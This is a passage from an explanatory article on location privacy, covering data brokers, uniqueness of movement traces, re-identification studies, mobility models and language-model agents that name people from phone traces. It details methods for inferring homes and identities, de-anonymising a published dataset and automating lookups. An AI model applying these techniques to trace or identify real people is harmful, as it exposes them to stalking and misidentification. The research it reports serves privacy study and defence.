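# Privacy and surveillance risks from models that infer location and movement over time

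## Movement data, photographs and the models that use them

Location privacy is a person's ability to keep others from learning where they are, where they have been and where they usually go. Learning this once meant following someone or questioning their neighbours. Phones, cameras and social media now record the same information during everyday life, and two kinds of artificial intelligence model make those records more revealing. A mobility model learns from the recorded movements of many people and predicts where someone will go next, or generates realistic artificial movements. A vision-language model, the kind of system behind chatbots that accept images, answers in text and can often work out where a photograph was taken, although it was not designed to do so.

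### Points and traces

The basic unit of movement data is the spatio-temporal point, a person's recorded place and time, each at a stated precision. The points for one person or device, in time order, form a trace, or trajectory. Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, write it as T = [(p₁, t₁), (p₂, t₂), …], where each p is a position, such as a latitude and longitude, and each t is a timestamp.

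A more precise spatio-temporal point reveals more because fewer people match it. Very few people would match "at the hospital's east entrance at 7.02 on Tuesday", while perhaps a hundred thousand would match "somewhere in the north of the city on Tuesday morning".

### Where the records come from

Phone-mast records are the oldest large source of movement data. A phone company logs each call or text message with the mast that handled it, and *Human Mobility* (2017) stresses that the log gives the position of the mast, not the phone. Locations are therefore precise to about 100 metres in cities but only to kilometres in the countryside, where masts are further apart, according to *Inequality, Crime and Public Health* (2022). A phone that makes no calls and sends no texts leaves no points in these logs. Records of data connections fill some of the gaps, since a phone creates one whenever it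 uploads or downloads something. The company knows its subscribers by name, and US phone companies have sold access to their customers' locations. In June 2026 the Supreme Court sided 8–1 with the telecoms regulator in its attempt to fine AT&T and Verizon for doing so, a ruling covered in Techdirt's *location data* pages.

Location collected through advertising is much more precise. Many apps contain ready-made code from advertising companies, called software development kits. In *Developers*, an investigation for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Cohen and Budington (2026) identified several kits that collect and share location by default once the user has let the app use it. According to EFF (2026), a developer who overlooks one setting can expose every user, and the data flows into systems that location brokers use to track people.

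According to the *Mobilewalla Complaint* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, an app with an advertising slot to fill sends a "bid request" to an automated auction. The request contains the phone's advertising ID (a code that Apple's or Google's operating system assigns to each device) and, if the user has location sharing switched on, its precise location. Every bidder can read the request, including those who lose. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla, a data broker (a company that buys, combines and sells personal data), kept data from auctions it had lost, against the rules of the exchanges that ran them. It also alleged that in 2019 Mobilewalla gathered, by its own estimate, more than 273 million advertising IDs with locations attached.

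Reported accuracy figures suggest that a good phone location signal usually identifies the building a person is in, but probably not the room. The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc* quotes the data broker's guidance that signals "should be at least 5 decimal places of precision". The FTC read this as about one metre, enough to tell which room a person is in. The fifth decimal place of a degree of latitude is worth about 1.1 metres, but it only shows how finely the position was recorded, and the phone may have measured it far less accurately. *Extracting Trips from Multi-Sourced Data for Mobility Pattern Analysis* (2019) examined app data from Cuebiq, a location-data company, and gives an accuracy of several metres with the GPS chip on, around 20 metres when the phone relied on Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and about 1,000 metres for a second cluster of records. Mobilewalla, another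 broker, advertised a radius of 25 metres.

Cuebiq's data comes from nearly 70 million devices, roughly 20% of the US, according to *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (2026).

Check-ins are location points that people publish on purpose, by announcing on a service such as Foursquare that they have arrived at a café or a gym. A typical record in *Spatio-Temporal Linkage over Location Enhanced Services* (2018) holds the user's Foursquare ID, the venue, its coordinates and the time. These records are precise, but they cover only the places a person chooses to share. Number-plate cameras record vehicles whether or not the driver agrees. Each record holds the plate, the time and the camera's fixed position, which locates the vehicle to within a stretch of road. They cover only vehicles, and only where somebody has installed a camera. Anyone with access to the vehicle register can trace a plate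 to its registered keeper, so a plate is closer to a name than an advertising ID is.

Photographs differ from the other data because their precision depends on the picture. A phone may write its coordinates into the image file as metadata, which makes the photograph as precise as a GPS record. Without metadata, an observer has to infer the location from what the picture shows, and may narrow it only to a continent or as far as a street corner. The time is also less certain, though the date of posting sets a latest possible date.

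### What removing names leaves behind

Phone companies generally remove customer identifiers before they give records to researchers, and brokers have long sold data without names. The usual method is to replace each name with a code, so that nobody can look a person up directly. This protects against casual snooping, but the code stays the same from one point to the next, because otherwise the points would not form a trace and the data would lose most of its value. The trace still shows where the phone spends the night and working hours, which clinic or church it visits, and how often.

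The FTC quotes a claim by Venntel, a Gravy Analytics subsidiary that sells to government customers, that location data gives insight into "patterns-of-life", meaning a person's regular places, times and contacts. In one demonstration, Venntel followed one device for 90 days and worked out its owner's "bed down location" and workplace. The FTC concluded that the data "is not anonymized". These are allegations from complaints, although the FTC later finalised orders against both brokers. Much of the evidence is the companies' own sales material.

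Some brokers sell tables that match advertising IDs to names and home addresses, so a buyer can identify people without studying their movements. Mobilewalla bought phone numbers already paired with advertising IDs, according to the FTC.

Some uses of a location trace do not require a name, because the advertising ID is enough to reach the phone. PhillyVoice's *Your phone knows you're at the doctor, and data brokers do, too* (2026) describes a leukaemia patient in San Diego who kept receiving advertisements for fake cancer cures during visits to the oncologist and who blames data brokers.

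Uniqueness, re-identification and location inference are different things, though discussions of location privacy often confuse them. A trace is unique if only its owner matches a given few points in the dataset, and uniqueness studies measure how few points are enough. Uniqueness alone does not reveal whose trace it is. Re-identification attaches a name to the trace using outside information, such as an address list or a colleague's memory of when someone left work. In location inference, a model works out a place from new evidence, such as a holiday photograph of a person whose name is already known, and this does not require a dataset of traces.

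### Models trained on movement

The two main tasks for mobility models are next-location prediction and trajectory generation (*MotiveMob*, 2026). In prediction, the model receives the start of a trace and returns the next place. *Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026) expresses this as a function f(l₁, …, lₖ) → lₖ₊₁, where each l is the location in one of a series of successive time slots of, say, half an hour. The paper compares this to language modelling, with places as words and traces as sentences. In generation, the model produces whole sequences of places and times that belong to no real person but resemble the original traces in aggregate. Planners want these synthetic traces because real ones are hard to obtain.

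That scarcity has also held back large general-purpose "foundation" models of movement, which developers train once on broad data and then apply to many tasks. *Industrial Kinematic Trajectory Model (IKTM)* (2026) reports that one early example, UniTraj, was trained on 2.45 million trajectories in 70 countries. UniTraj can predict, classify and generate trajectories and fill gaps in them, according to *Towards Urban General Intelligence* (2024).

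In *Breaking Data Silos*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) present MoveGCL, a model built from six city datasets without any data owner having to give raw records to another. It divides each city into 500-metre squares and each day into half-hour slots, and learns to predict which square a person will visit next. When a new city's data arrives, a frozen copy of the earlier model generates synthetic traces for the old cities, and the updated model trains on these alongside the new city's real traces. Yuan and colleagues describe this as strong privacy protection. It removes one obvious hazard, but leaves open how much of the real traces remains in the model and its synthetic output. In *Synthetic Human Mobility Data Generation*, a review of the field, Pang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) warn that synthetic data does not automatically guarantee privacy.

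*TraXion* (Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model based on the observation that each person has a persistent "signature" in the places they visit. For each user in the training data, the model learns a list of numbers that represents this signature. Training pulls the model's representation of each visit towards the list of the person who made it and away from other people's. After further training for each task, the model predicts the next visit, flags unusual behaviour and infers which users may know each other. Hsu and colleagues have good technical reasons for wanting these abilities, but the abilities depend on the model keeping the information that distinguishes one person from another.

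### Models that were never built for location

General-purpose models have begun to do both jobs without being trained specifically for them. Researchers now give ordinary language models a list of someone's recent places and ask them to predict the next one. *Towards Efficient and Evidence-grounded Mobility Prediction with LLM-Driven Agent* (2026) tests such a system on three datasets. The map squares in one dataset have no real place names, so the researchers had a language model describe each square from the mix of shops and services in it.

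Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, from a project with three universities, shows that widely available vision-language models can work out where personal photographs were taken even after someone has removed the GPS metadata. *Not Where You Think* (2026) uses 525 outdoor photographs from around the world and filters out landmark-like images to avoid results that depend on famous buildings.

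### Three routes to exposure

A fictional hospital nurse works rotating shifts, rents a flat across town and has a weather app with permission to use her location. The app's advertising code has put several months of her movements into a commercial dataset, under an advertising ID rather than her name. The data include weekly visits to a clinic that she has told nobody about. She also posts photographs on a public account in her own name: the view from her balcony, a café, the park where she runs. The platform strips the photographs' metadata. Her situation is not unusual. In a real case, the FTC alleged that the data broker Mobilewalla drew virtual boundaries around certain healthcare centres and employees' home addresses so that a client could "poach these nurses" for a competitor.

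Training-data leakage, in which a model reveals facts about the people whose data it learned from, is one way to expose the nurse. If a company trains a mobility model on the dataset and offers predictions to customers, the adversary is anyone who can query the model and already knows part of her routine. Kouam and colleagues describe an attacker who queries a model with a person's known workplace and receives the places that person usually visits afterwards, possibly including a home or a clinic. The nurse's workplace alone might be too little, since hundreds of people leave the same hospital every morning and the model may return their most common next stop. A longer stretch of her trace would narrow the result to her. The attack works only if the model was trained on her data, and it cannot reveal anything about her after that data ends.

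Location inference has neither limit. The adversary needs only new evidence and access to a capable general model, so a stranger with the balcony photograph and a chatbot could make the inference. The nurse need not appear in anyone's training data, and deleting her records from every broker's files would not prevent it. Cherigui and colleagues make a similar distinction for generators that take in real traces and return altered ones. They separate the risk to people in the training data from the risk to people whose records someone feeds in at the time of use.

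A mobility model can expose a night-shift worker's movements either by memorising her data or by learning what people generally do after night shifts. If it receives this morning's location points and correctly predicts that she will go home to sleep, the prediction alone does not show which happened. Researchers study memorisation largely to distinguish the two.

The remaining route is assembly, which combines many separate clues into a record of one person's movements. The adversary, perhaps a former partner, an investigator or a state agency, usually has a particular target and a lot of material that looks harmless item by item. The balcony gives a neighbourhood, the café gives a habit, and a remark about a night shift gives a time. A model can process years of such posts with little effort, while only an unusually determined person would do so by hand. The adversary may also have broker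 data, possibly from a breach rather than a purchase. Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data* notes that Gravy Analytics reportedly suffered a data breach days before the FTC finalised its order against the company. If the places and times in the nurse's posts match only one trace in that data, the adversary can link her name to the trace and to the clinic that appears in it.

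## How few points single out one person's movements

In studies of phone records, GPS logs and check-ins, two to five known places and times are usually enough to single out one trace. But these figures assume the adversary has perfect information, and real adversaries tend to do worse with the same number of points.

### Measuring uniqueness

Uniqueness, which some researchers call unicity, is the share of people in a dataset who are the only match for p known points from their own trace. Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues (2018), in *There goes Wally*, write the test out in full. Pick a person u at random and draw p points at random from u's trace. Then go through every trace in the dataset and count how many contain all of those points. The count, ν, is never below 1, because u's own trace always contains them. If ν = 1, nobody else fits and u is unique for that draw. After many draws,

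uniqueness with p points = (number of draws with ν = 1) ÷ (number of draws).

Two points match when they fall in the same area and time slot, so the result depends on how large the areas and slots are.

*Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing*, a survey by Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues (2019), includes an invented table of six people with five points each. Bob and Charlie are in the same place at 07.10, 07.13 and 16.53. Erin and Frank are in the same place once, at 03.44. Alice and Dave are never at the same place and time as anyone else.

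Two of Bob's five points are his alone, and he shares the other three with Charlie, so one random point singles him out 40% of the time. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only shared points, so a random pair singles him out 70% of the time. Only one of the ten possible triples fails to single him out, and any four points are enough.

| Person | Points shared | 1 known point | 2 known points | 3 known points | 4 known points |
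|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bob | three, with Charlie | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Charlie | three, with Bob | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Dave | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Erin | one, with Frank | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Frank | one, with Erin | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Uniqueness | | 73% | 90% | 97% | 100% |

Under this measure, a person is identified only when one candidate remains. Someone who knows only that Bob was at the 07.10 and 07.13 locations can narrow six candidates to two, but Bob still counts as hidden.

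### Why four points are enough

The best-known result comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), in which Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, César Hidalgo and colleagues ran this test on fifteen months of call records from 1.5 million people in a small European country. Four random points, each giving an hour and a phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of people.

A few points are enough because each one rules out most of the remaining people. Suppose that 1% of users share any given point, and that sharing one point makes a person no more likely to share the next. Of the 1.5 million users, on average 15,000 would match a person's first point, 150 would match the first two and 1.5 would match the first three. Only 0.015 other people would match all four (1.5 million × 0.01⁴).

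Both assumptions are wrong. Real points are often shared by far fewer than 1% of people. The mobile network that Pyrgelis and colleagues studied had more than 30 million users, and an average location saw somewhat over 3,000 of them in a day, or about one in 10,000. If points were independent, two of them would match an average of 0.3 other users, and three would match practically none. In fact, it took three or four points from a single day to isolate one trace.

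Part of the gap comes from popular places, where a random point is more likely to fall. The rest comes from routine. In *Understanding individual human mobility patterns*, González, Hidalgo and Barabási (2008) found that people keep returning to a few places, so one point often implies another. Suppose a woman's first known point is her home mast on Monday evening, which 15,000 people share. If her second is the same mast on Tuesday evening, it might remove only half of them, since most of the neighbours are home again too. Her office mast then cuts 7,500 to 75, and the same office the next day cuts 75 to about 38, so four points leave 38 people instead of a small fraction of one.

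Still, 95% of people were unique, which suggests that most points are rare enough to outweigh the repetition in most people's lives. Four is also an average for random points, and it may take many more to single out someone whose known points all come from one daily routine.

### What blurring the data achieves

The obvious defence is to publish vaguer points. De Montjoye and colleagues merged neighbouring masts and lengthened the time slots, and fitted a formula to the results:

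uniqueness = α − (v × h)^β

Here v is the number of masts in each merged area, h is the number of hours in each slot, α is a constant and β = 0.157 − 0.007p. With four points (p = 4), β is 0.129. At the original precision v × h is 1, so α is about 1.95 if uniqueness is 95%.

Suppose a phone company merges its masts in pairs and reports times in four-hour slots. The data are then eight times coarser (v × h = 8), and 8^0.129 is about 1.31, so 64% of people are still unique. For an adversary who knows ten points, the same coarsening lowers uniqueness less, by about 20 percentage points, because β falls to 0.087.

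Yin, Wang and colleagues (2015) provide an independent check in *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. In 34 days of call records from 4.57 million people in Shenzhen, four points singled out about 75% of people, and the share levelled off near 80% as more points were added. Only 37% of these users averaged a call a day, and people who rarely use their phones leave few points to match. Merging masts into squares 2.8 km wide cut the 75% to 40%, a fall of 35 percentage points. Shenzhen had 3,036 masts on 1,952 square kilometres, so each square held about 12 masts, and the European formula predicts a fall of 38 percentage points for that amount of merging. With eight known points, the formula predicts a fall of 29 percentage points but the measured fall was 16, so more people remained unique after merging than the formula predicts.

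The blurring made Yin and colleagues' data much less useful. They measured how much it distorted estimates of the number of people travelling between each pair of districts. With four or more known points, the first reductions in risk came with the largest distortions.

Some studies found larger gains from blurring. Pyrgelis and colleagues cut the chance of a match by up to a factor of four by making times 12 times coarser or areas 25 times coarser. Their traces covered only one day, so blurring had less to hide. GPS data identify people more easily before any blurring. In *Spatio-Temporal Techniques for User Identification by means of GPS Mobility Data* (2015), a single point singled out 89.5% of people in one dataset, and dropping decimal places from the coordinates generally lowered uniqueness. However, that dataset had only 182 people, and people are easier to single out in a small group.

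Even where blurring works well on average, it promises nothing to any one person, unlike the calibrated noise of differential privacy.

### Whether a large population hides people

A larger dataset should contain more people who match the same known points. If a random stranger matches all the points with probability q, the chance that none of the other N − 1 people does is (1 − q)^(N−1). If each of four points independently matches 1% of people, q is 0.01⁴, and that chance is 98.5% for 1.5 million people but only 55% for 60 million. A fifth point at 1% raises the chance for 60 million people to 99.4%.

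Khaled El Emam, a specialist in de-identification (removing or altering details that identify people in a dataset), argued that high uniqueness was an artefact of small datasets. Working from a study of card payments, he estimated that four points would single out only 1% of people among roughly 20 million.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested El Emam's method on three months of call records from one million people, with hourly times and areas of about one square kilometre. The method assumes that everyone in the full dataset is either unique or has exactly one double. Someone with a double looks unique in a sample if the double is left out, which happens four times in five when 200,000 people are sampled from the million. Two known points singled out 86% of such a sample, so if a is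 the share who are unique in the full dataset, 0.86 = a + 0.8(1 − a), which gives a = 0.30. The true share for the million was 0.69. Farzanehfar and colleagues also prove that the method always returns the lowest estimate that any dataset could produce. The 1% is therefore weak evidence that large datasets are safe.

Their own claim has two parts, the first of which is a lower bound. For any q, (1 − q)^(N−1) falls more and more slowly as N grows, and so does its average over everybody. A straight line that continues the slope measured between 900,000 and one million people must therefore run below the real curve. For four points, that line reaches 73% at 20 million people and 22% at 60 million. For five points, it is still at 87% at 60 million.

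The second figure, that four points single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million, is an estimate from a simulation. The simulation gives each person ten neighbouring masts and a number of records, with times and places drawn at the frequencies in the real data. Its results closely matched the measured uniqueness up to one million people. Farzanehfar and colleagues then tested 63 variants of the simulation. At 20 million people, four points singled out 88% of people on average across the variants, but only 43% in the lowest. The real figure for a large country is probably much closer to 93% than to 22%, since the straight line behind the 22% gives only a crude lower bound, but it would be unwise to quote 93% as a measurement.

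The same simulations overestimated uniqueness when they spread people's masts at random across the country or treated every hour as equally busy. Shuffling the pairing of times and places in the real traces barely changed uniqueness.

The floor assumes that traces are independent of each other, which is not true for some people. In *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, acquaintances' movements could provide up to 94% of the information that predicts a person's own. This hardly matters for a whole country, but it might for a couple who live and work together, although their call records would still differ because they do not phone at the same moments.

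### What an adversary has to go on

The weakness of this test is that it draws the known points at random from the same trace they are used to find, so they always match it perfectly. An adversary's information is neither random nor a perfect match.

Outsiders are most likely to know where someone lives and works, so Yin and colleagues tested an adversary who knows a person's most-visited places but not the times of the visits. Among people who averaged at least a call a day, the top two places singled out 17% and the top three 49%. Across all users, the figures were 6% and 18%. These are far below the 75% singled out by four random points with times. However, Pyrgelis and colleagues found that people were easier to single out from points in unpopular places or during working hours than from random points, and that people who travelled widely were also easier to single out. An adversary who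 knows about one unusual trip may therefore be more likely to single someone out than one who knows their address.

The larger problem is that two records of the same person rarely agree. Wang, Gao and colleagues ran the most thorough test of this in *De-anonymization of Mobility Trajectories* (2018). They had a week of phone-network traces for 2.16 million people in Shanghai, in which five random points singled out over 75% of people. They also had locations that the Weibo social network's app recorded for 56,683 of the same people. They knew which trace belonged to each person, so they could check whether an attack had found the right one.

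The researchers tried seven published attacks, each of which ranks the phone traces by how well they fit a person's app locations. Each attack's score, called hit-precision, is 1 if the right trace comes first and falls in steps to 0 below a chosen rank. The best attack scored about 20%. Because second and third places earn partial credit, it ranked the right trace first for at most about 20% of people. The test was also easier than a real attack, because every target was certain to be in the phone data.

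The two sources often did not match. More than 37% of the Weibo locations were over 2 km from where the phone network placed the person in the same time slot, and only 30% fell in the same time slot as the matching network record. Wang and colleagues list several causes, including apps that reuse old positions to save battery, poor GPS reception indoors, and people who check in to places they have not visited. The app data also had only about four records per person.

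They then built attacks that allow for such errors by treating each outside location as a noisy and possibly late version of the true one, and by filling gaps in the phone trace from the person's habits. Allowing for errors in time helped more than allowing for errors in place, probably because people can move only a limited distance, while a timestamp can be wrong by any amount. The best version scored 41% for people with more than ten app records and over 77% for those with about ten distinct places. Few people were that exposed, since users averaged fewer than two distinct places. For the typical user in 2016, uniqueness greatly overstated what an attack could do, though the gap could shrink with more outside data or better attacks.

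The target may also be missing from the data. Yin and colleagues' records covered nearly 30% of Shenzhen's population, and Pyrgelis and colleagues warn that a search of one operator's customers can turn up a stranger when the right person uses another network. In the earlier example of 1.5 million traces and points that 1% of people share, if the target has a 30% chance of being in the data, a lone match on four points would be the wrong person about 3% of the time. With three points, which 1.5 strangers match on average, a lone match would be the wrong person nearly 80% of the time.

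A few points can also single out a person's trace only if that person's points have already been linked. Publishers of GPS trips, such as bicycle rides, can leave out user IDs so that trips by the same person aren't linked. The attack in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* (2025) regroups such trips using assumptions about city dwellers' routines. A milder defence is to keep the IDs but change them regularly. The operator in Pyrgelis and colleagues' study changed them every day. Three or four points could still single out a trace, but each match exposed one day of movements instead of fifteen months.

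A trace can be unique without being tied to a name, though readers often confuse the two. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health* describes the 2013 result as a way to identify users "with an accuracy of 95%", but de Montjoye and colleagues did not name anyone. Even the roughly 97% uniqueness that *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports for two points in YJMob100K, a Japanese dataset, does not by itself reveal anyone's name.

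In a 2014 defence of de-identification, Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro stressed that the study had not put names to people, and added that four points about a person are hard to obtain. Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied in *No silver bullet* that the study set out to measure a fact about human behaviour, whereas the share of people an adversary can name depends on what other data that adversary holds. They seem right about the names. They also pointed out that many people publish such points themselves, and that two random points were enough to single out over half the people in the study. They suggested that the two points would often be home and work, but this argument is weaker at mast precision, given the 17% in Shenzhen. App data that locate a person's building would make the pair far more identifying.

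They also called any estimate of re-identification risk arbitrary. El Emam's team had put the risk in a set of hospital records at 0.84%. Narayanan assumed instead that an adversary knew the year of each visit, and got up to 12.5%. The criticism also applies to estimates of uniqueness, which depend on how many points the researcher assumes the adversary has and how exact those points are. El Emam and Arbuckle answered in *De-Identification* that nobody had called the technique a silver bullet and that it remains a key way to share data responsibly. The two sides disagree less about movement data than this exchange suggests. Cavoukian and Castro conceded that no known standard exists for de-identifying it, and that doing so while keeping it useful for most purposes is very difficult.

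## From a unique trace to a named person

Re-identification, unlike uniqueness, needs a second source that contains names, and something that appears both there and in the trace.

Suppose the nurse's phone is the only one in the broker's dataset that was at a supermarket at 18.10 one Tuesday. That point singles out her trace, but only someone who saw her there or has access to the shop's card payments could link it to her name. Her home singles out her trace less well because her neighbours live there too, but it is far more useful to a stranger trying to name her, since public directories list people by address.

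### Why home and work matter most

A stranger can also find a person's home without knowing anything about them, because it is usually where their phone is overnight. In *Inference Attacks on Location Tracks*, Krumm (2007) tried four simple ways of finding drivers' homes, using at least two weeks of GPS data from the cars of 172 people whose names and addresses he knew. The most accurate took the middle of the places where the car last stopped before 3 a.m. each day. For half of the drivers, it came within 61 metres of the true home. Krumm then looked up each estimated home in a free online phone directory that returned names near a given point, and took the nearest name. His best methods correctly named nine of the 172 drivers, or 5.2%.

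Most of the failures had little to do with the traces. When Krumm looked up the drivers' true addresses in the same directory, it returned the right person for only 33% of them, so even a perfect method of finding homes would have named only a third of the drivers. The directory had no entry for 43% of the addresses and somebody else's name for 11%, and the other 13% were in buildings with several homes. His mapping software was also weak, turning the estimated home into the correct street address for at most 12.8% of drivers. He expected both tools to improve. He also noted that an attacker might not be able to tell the right names from the wrong ones, which would make a 5% success rate much less useful.

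Krumm did not consider where people worked. Golle and Partridge's 2009 paper, *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, considered home and work locations together, using US Census Bureau data on where 103 million workers in 42 states lived and worked. The data were synthetic, but the bureau had designed them to preserve the pairing of home and work areas. For each worker, Golle and Partridge counted how many people, including that worker, had the same home and work areas.

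| Precision of home and work | Median worker | Most exposed 10% | Most exposed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census block (often one city block) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Census tract (about the size of a ZIP code) | 21 | 3 or fewer | 1 |
| County | 34,980 | 446 or fewer | 92 or fewer |

A typical tract is home to about 1,500 workers, so knowing only a person's home tract leaves many candidates. Also knowing their work tract reduces the number of candidates to 21 for the median worker. The number is larger for people who live and work in the same tract, but 94% of workers commute to a different one.

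Golle and Partridge did not name anyone, but they treated a worker with a unique pair as exposed even if no directory linked that pair to a name, because nobody can know in advance which lists an adversary will find. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to publish data. It also explains most of the difference between their result, in which most workers were unique, and Krumm's, which yielded nine names.

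### Linking a trace to someone already on file

The outside information can also be another trace, recorded under a known identity. Researchers have studied this under the name trajectory-user linking since 2017. A model learns each candidate's habits from traces labelled with their owners, then assigns an unlabelled trace to the most likely candidate. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Relational Knowledge Graph Enhanced Embedding for Trajectory-User Linking*, tested their version on Foursquare check-ins from New York, Tokyo and Jakarta. With 1,400 candidates in Jakarta, its first choice was right 10.67% more often than the best earlier method's.

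The task fits an adversary, such as a platform or an employer, that already holds movement records under people's names and wants to know which of those people produced a new anonymous record. It is much less useful for judging whether an adversary could identify someone whose records it doesn't hold, because the person who produced the anonymous record is always among the candidates.

Sometimes the adversary has to reassemble the trace first. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks* describes an attack that does this for trips without user IDs. The step that helped most was guessing where people live and grouping trips by home. The test assumed that the adversary knew four random points from a person's trace. For the most exposed quarter of participants in a Berlin dataset, the attack recovered 86% of the person's trips on average, and 4% of the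 trips it returned belonged to somebody else. In a Beijing dataset, the figures were 66% and 23%. The typical participant was less exposed. Both datasets had fewer than 75 people, most of them students or Microsoft employees.

Fitness apps often let users hide the ends of their trips, which should conceal where they live. Cutting 100 to 300 metres from each end made the attack somewhat less accurate in Berlin but did not weaken it in Beijing.

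### Undoing the disguise of a published dataset

A publisher can also try to prevent people from linking a dataset to outside information. YJMob100K contains 75 days of movement by 100,000 people in Japan. Its publishers kept the traces whole but withheld the city and the dates. Places became squares on an unlabelled grid, and dates became day 0 to day 74. The traces remained just as unique, since relabelling places and dates does not change which traces overlap. But someone who remembers seeing a colleague at a concert cannot look for the colleague's trace without knowing which square and which day to search.

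In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, researchers recovered the city and the dates. To find the city, they compared the density of the recorded points with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. The publishers might have rotated or mirrored the grid, so the researchers tried all eight orientations against each city, and one matched Nagoya almost perfectly. They then shifted the map in small steps until the match stopped improving, which tied every grid square to real coordinates.

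The researchers worked out the dates from people's routines. They sorted the days into two groups by how activity rose and fell, which gave a pattern of five working days and two days off. Four Mondays and a Tuesday also looked like days off. The researchers searched the Japanese calendar from 2015 to 2024 for a starting date that would put a public holiday on all five, and only 15 September 2019 did. The Tuesday was the holiday for the emperor's enthronement ceremony. The sorting also marked one Wednesday in November as a day off, which no holiday explains, but there is good independent evidence for the starting date. Activity collapsed on day 27, which would be 12 October 2019, when Typhoon Hagibis reached Japan. Crowds at a Nagoya exhibition centre also grew on the dates of six known events.

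Restoring the real places and dates let outsiders search for points they knew, which made the 97% uniqueness for two points a practical risk. A single point isolated 13% of people. The two squares where someone spent nights and working hours isolated 68%, and adding their most-visited other square raised this to 91%. Adding noise to each point did not hide the city.

The researchers chose not to name anyone, and reported the problem to the dataset's publishers and to data-protection authorities. A stranger could not easily name people from this dataset, because each square is about 500 metres across and a directory search of the sort Krumm used would return the names of a whole neighbourhood. But a colleague who knew roughly where someone lived and worked could often identify that person's trace without any other information.

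### Agents that look people up

A stranger with more precise data still has to search for the person's identity, which used to take a skilled person. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) gave this work to language-model agents, which can search the web, read what they find and choose their next step without a person directing them. The agents received one device's trace at a time and could use only public sources. They could not use fake profiles or contact anyone.

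The agents first estimate where the device's owner lives and works. They match those places to addresses and check whether the home is a house or a block of flats. They then look for people linked to those places in public sources, and seek independent confirmation of the leading candidate. Checks between the stages end the search if the evidence is too weak.

The 43 participants, all in Switzerland, had agreed to the experiment and supplied their real names, home addresses and work addresses. Thees and colleagues generated three weeks of artificial location points around each person's real home and workplace instead of tracking them, and added invented leisure stops to make the task harder. They also searched the web themselves and concluded that 25 of the participants could be named from public sources.

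The agents correctly named 18 of those 25 (72%), or 42% of all 43 participants. Of the 19 names they gave, one was wrong. In two more cases they found the right household but not the person, which still reveals a surname. In another two, they found the right name but stopped because the evidence failed the checks. An attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes, and with four running at a time, all 43 finished within a day. Including failed attempts, each correct name cost about $5.35.

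Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, but this overstates the progress, because Krumm's figure covers all his drivers and theirs covers only people whom public sources could name. Among all participants, the rates are 42% and 5%. Among those whom public sources could name, they are 72% and about 16%, since Krumm's directory correctly listed roughly 57 of his drivers and he named nine. The improvement is still large, but their low error rate may matter more, because an attacker who gets 18 of 19 names right does not have Krumm's problem of telling good guesses from bad.

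Thees and colleagues did not test the agents against a human analyst, so how they compare is unknown. The only people who searched by hand were the researchers, who already had the answers. They think an analyst would probably take longer, and they base the size of the advantage on an earlier experiment in which language models guessed personal details from short texts about 240 times faster than people and at about a hundredth of the cost. Those ratios may not apply here, because finding a person from a trace is a longer task with more ways to go wrong. It is safer to say that the agents need no human attention, so one person can run thousands of searches.

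Agents have also done well at linking other kinds of data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) revisited a well-known attack on Netflix data, giving agents very little information about each person. The agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for the matching method from the original 2008 attack. In another test, an agent using Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although its task did not require identifying anyone.

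### How far the Swiss result carries

The participants were a convenience sample and unusually easy to look up. Of the 43, 33 appeared by name on a company website and 32 had a LinkedIn profile. The agents more readily named the 19 who were listed in a public residential register. With so few participants, sampling error alone means the true success rate for people like them could be anywhere from about 28% to 57%, and the rate for a broker's whole dataset could be lower still.

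The error rate would probably rise too. The agents gave a wrong name to one of the 18 participants who could not be fully named. If only a tenth of the people in a broker's dataset could be named, and the agents performed as before on each group, they would correctly name 7.2% of the dataset and wrongly name 5%, so about four names in ten would be wrong. This estimate relies on a single error, but the direction is clear because each additional person who cannot be found is another chance to name somebody else. A wrong name also harms an innocent person by linking them to a stranger's movements.

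A Swiss federal register also helped the agents by recording how many homes each building contains, so they could judge when an address was specific enough to continue. Many other countries have similar registers, but without one the agents would have to guess from poorer information. Even with the register, blocks of flats were the main obstacle. Just over half of the participants lived in buildings with more than one household, where the right address may still leave dozens of possible residents.

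The most serious doubt about the study is whether its simulated traces resemble real ones. Thees and colleagues had examined real broker data and imitated its gaps and errors, but they did not fit the simulation to it statistically. The simulated phones stayed mostly at home overnight, and the positions they recorded were scattered around the true address. Real phones often report positions that are off by 20 metres or more, enough to point to the house next door, which could make people harder to name. But real traces also include habits that could help identify someone, such as a weekly visit to a sports club that publishes its members' names. The agents had nothing like this to check in the simulated leisure stops. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The study is good evidence that agents can name people from their home and work locations alone, but only weak evidence of how many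 people they could name in data on sale today.

### What falling costs do to the legal test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, a passage explaining how to read the law, data is anonymous if no one could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the technology available. Re-identification can remain possible as long as its likelihood is insignificant in practice.

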